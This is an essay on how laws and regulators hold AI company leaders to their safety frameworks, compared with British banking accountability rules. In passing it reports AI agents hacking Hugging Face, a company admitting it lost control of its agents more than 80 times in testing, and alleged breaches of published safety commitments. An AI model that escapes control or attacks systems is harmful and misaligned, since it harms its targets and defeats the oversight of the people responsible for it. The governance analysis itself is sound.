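Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, wanted to know who had written a letter criticising a senior recruit and his own part in the hiring. His staff told him not to look for the author. He later asked again, and the bank's security team sought help from an American law enforcement agency. For this interference with a protected channel for complaints, Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, which brought his total penalty to a little over £1.1 million. He kept his job for another three years, and the penalty, though real, was probably bearable for someone on his salary.

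Staley's second case brought heavier penalties. In 2023, two years after he left Barclays, the FCA decided to ban him and fine him £1.8 million for letting the bank send it a misleading letter in 2019 about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

Abarca's case is less comforting for a safety officer. TSB's move to new systems locked many customers out of their accounts, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The only executive they fined was Abarca, whose written responsibilities covered the technology. A chief executive who sets the launch date can therefore fare better than the subordinate who signs off on it, which gives the subordinate a strong reason to refuse if she can do so without losing her job.

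Odey's case is the most relevant to founders. According to the FCA, he used his majority shareholding to dismiss his firm's whole executive committee on Christmas Eve 2021, shortly before it was due to consider complaints about his behaviour towards female staff. He then made himself the committee's only member. Company law allowed him to do this, but the FCA treated it as a lack of integrity. A regulator that licenses individuals can punish a leader for removing an overseer even when he had the votes to do it, but no American agency has that power over the head of an AI company.

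All these penalties came years after the events. In July 2025 the British government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer jobs.

### What AI laws do to a leader who ignores a role

AI laws apply to companies rather than to their individual leaders. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

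None of these measures applies personally to a chief executive who overrules the monitoring executive. The fine could still be large enough to concern the board, and an order to withdraw the model would reverse the release he wanted. But these powers are four months old, and an investigation could easily take longer than that.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. If developers materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A leader can still rewrite a rule shortly before a launch, but must explain the change soon afterwards.

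Breaking the framework costs up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A penalty of that size wouldn't deter a chief executive who expects to gain $30 million by releasing three weeks early. An early draft of the law set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The amendments that lowered it also excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

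Legislators made similar cuts to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they reduced the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act's stricter duties, like California's main ones, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

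| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

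Small fines might deter a company that expected to be caught every time. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, tips from staff and his own suspicions. New York's final act also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but Illinois's new law will require large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, as the accountancy firm KPMG notes.

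The first serious incident exposed another gap in California's SB 53, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that the governor should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors.

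### Has anyone enforced a company's own framework?

The first allegation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex lacked certain safeguards. OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company's tests suggested the model couldn't do this, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

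The advisory group seems to have backed the reading that allowed the release, so nobody with a known role was overruled, and the group's agreement became part of the company's legal defence. This is awkward for people who hope that written roles will restrain leaders. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI could have clarified it before the launch instead of in the safety report that came with the model.

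The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public penalty or court ruling has followed. This could mean that the state found no breach, is still investigating, or had more urgent things to do.

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, raised a second problem when they argued that a model already running inside OpenAI appeared to meet the framework's definition of "Critical" hacking ability, a level that requires safeguards before development can continue. Calvin asked through Fortune (2026) whether OpenAI disputed this. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The announcement may be connected to Calvin's question, but OpenAI was also running its own tests at the time.

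A third complaint, which is easier to check, concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the safety reports for OpenAI's next three major releases contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

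OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier. Neither sum would change a launch date. A missing tier also doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected the risk, since staff could have studied loss of control without publishing one. Still, the company wrote the promise itself, only months earlier, to satisfy this law.

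The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies set aside safety promises that conflict with a release. The group looks for broken promises, so it will seldom notice when a company delays a model to keep one.

### California's lawsuit

The strongest legal action so far appears to rest on laws much older than any AI legislation, rather than on SB 53. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable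 Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of these tests. The California Attorney General's Office writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under this approach, a published safety policy can count against a company in court even if no AI law requires the company to follow it, because the policy shows what the company told the public it was doing.

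None of this has been tested at trial, and the attorney general has an interest in describing the facts dramatically. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers has trouble learning what happened in July, a regulator without them would have little hope of finding out whether a chief executive overruled his safety staff.

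The state is seeking an injunction as well as money. If a court ordered OpenAI to monitor every test, for example, the company's leaders couldn't rewrite the order as they can OpenAI's own framework, and ignoring it would put them in contempt of court.

Unlike California, Florida named an executive as a defendant. Its lawsuit of 1 June 2026 is against Altman personally and five OpenAI companies, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit concerns the safety of ChatGPT's users, particularly children, rather than a breach of a safety framework. But the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman and OpenAI disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If a court accepted that argument, a chief executive would have a personal reason to take a safety officer's written objection seriously.

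### Protection for people who report a breach

A regulator that can't inspect a company depends on insiders for information, and insiders can lose a lot by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. After the press reported this, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms.

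SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety officer in the Monday case would qualify. An engineer on the product team who noticed the same problem might not, although she could have some protection under California's general employment law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists contractors among those protected, but an amendment removed them, according to the legislature's analysis.

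The act may help most inside the company, by keeping the board informed. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. In 2023, Toner and her colleagues relied for information on two executives who were afraid of being found out. The required reports give a board a source of information that the chief executive can't easily cut off, but a quarterly schedule is far too slow when a release is days away.

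New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has covered staff who report breaches of the AI Act. Staley's case suggests that such protection may do little when the chief executive is the one trying to identify the whistleblower. Barclays had a whistleblowing policy, and its staff advised him to stop.

### Promises to Washington

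The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

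The standards will matter more than the teams. Researchers found no measure by which American banks became safer after they had to add risk committees following the financial crisis, and an AI company could meet the first deadline by renaming a department. A standard would be harder to satisfy if it let the auditors read the safety team's recommendation for each release and compare it with what the chief executive did. A company that misses either deadline breaks a voluntary promise, so the main consequence would be political.

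The FTC could give such promises more weight, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. CBS News reported that it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic covering safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency hasn't announced a finding against either company. It would have to show that a broken safety promise mattered to customers, which is harder for a promise to test for biological risks than for a promise about privacy.

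When the FTC does win, it can write responsibilities into an order. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook cost the company $5 billion and required a board committee on privacy, whose members Zuckerberg could not remove by himself. He also had to certify the company's compliance regularly and faced personal penalties for a false certification. In 2023, an order about a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly bound its chief executive personally, with security requirements that also apply to his later jobs at other companies of a certain size. These orders come closer to the British regime than anything in the new AI laws. But each followed a scandal, and the FTC had caught Facebook once before.

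### The temptation to write less down

Critics of legal liability think it mostly produces paperwork. They argue that managers spend their time proving they took reasonable steps, and that lawyers advise against recording doubts that might later appear in court. Companies could also respond by promising less. Under SB 53, a developer may owe a fine if it forgets to publish a risk tier it promised, but owes nothing if it never mentioned tiers.

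The frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve they examined overall scores between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Fear of liability can't be the main explanation, because most of these companies wrote their frameworks before any law made them enforceable, but it could discourage companies from improving them. Legislators can limit this effect by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU Code does in much more detail than SB 53.

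Google's chat policy shows that the worry about records is realistic. For years, to avoid creating evidence, Google let internal chat messages disappear after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, even when the company was facing lawsuits. In a case brought by the games company Epic, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google, and Google lost.

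Similarly, Boeing's board minutes showed little discussion of aircraft safety, and the judge inferred that there had been little. A board that wants protection from an oversight claim therefore has more reason to record that it asked about safety than to record how strongly someone objected. Since 2025, Delaware has also limited the documents that shareholders can normally demand before they sue, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. This makes it harder for them to obtain an email in which a safety officer objected.

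Paperwork can still be useful, because a manager who needs proof that he took reasonable steps may have to take some. Abarca might have avoided his fine by asking the supplier more questions. Paperwork requirements work best when the law specifies which records must exist. British banks, for example, can't leave responsibilities off the map. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a company to record who objected to a release or who overruled them, so after the Monday case an investigator could find complete published test results but no record of the argument.
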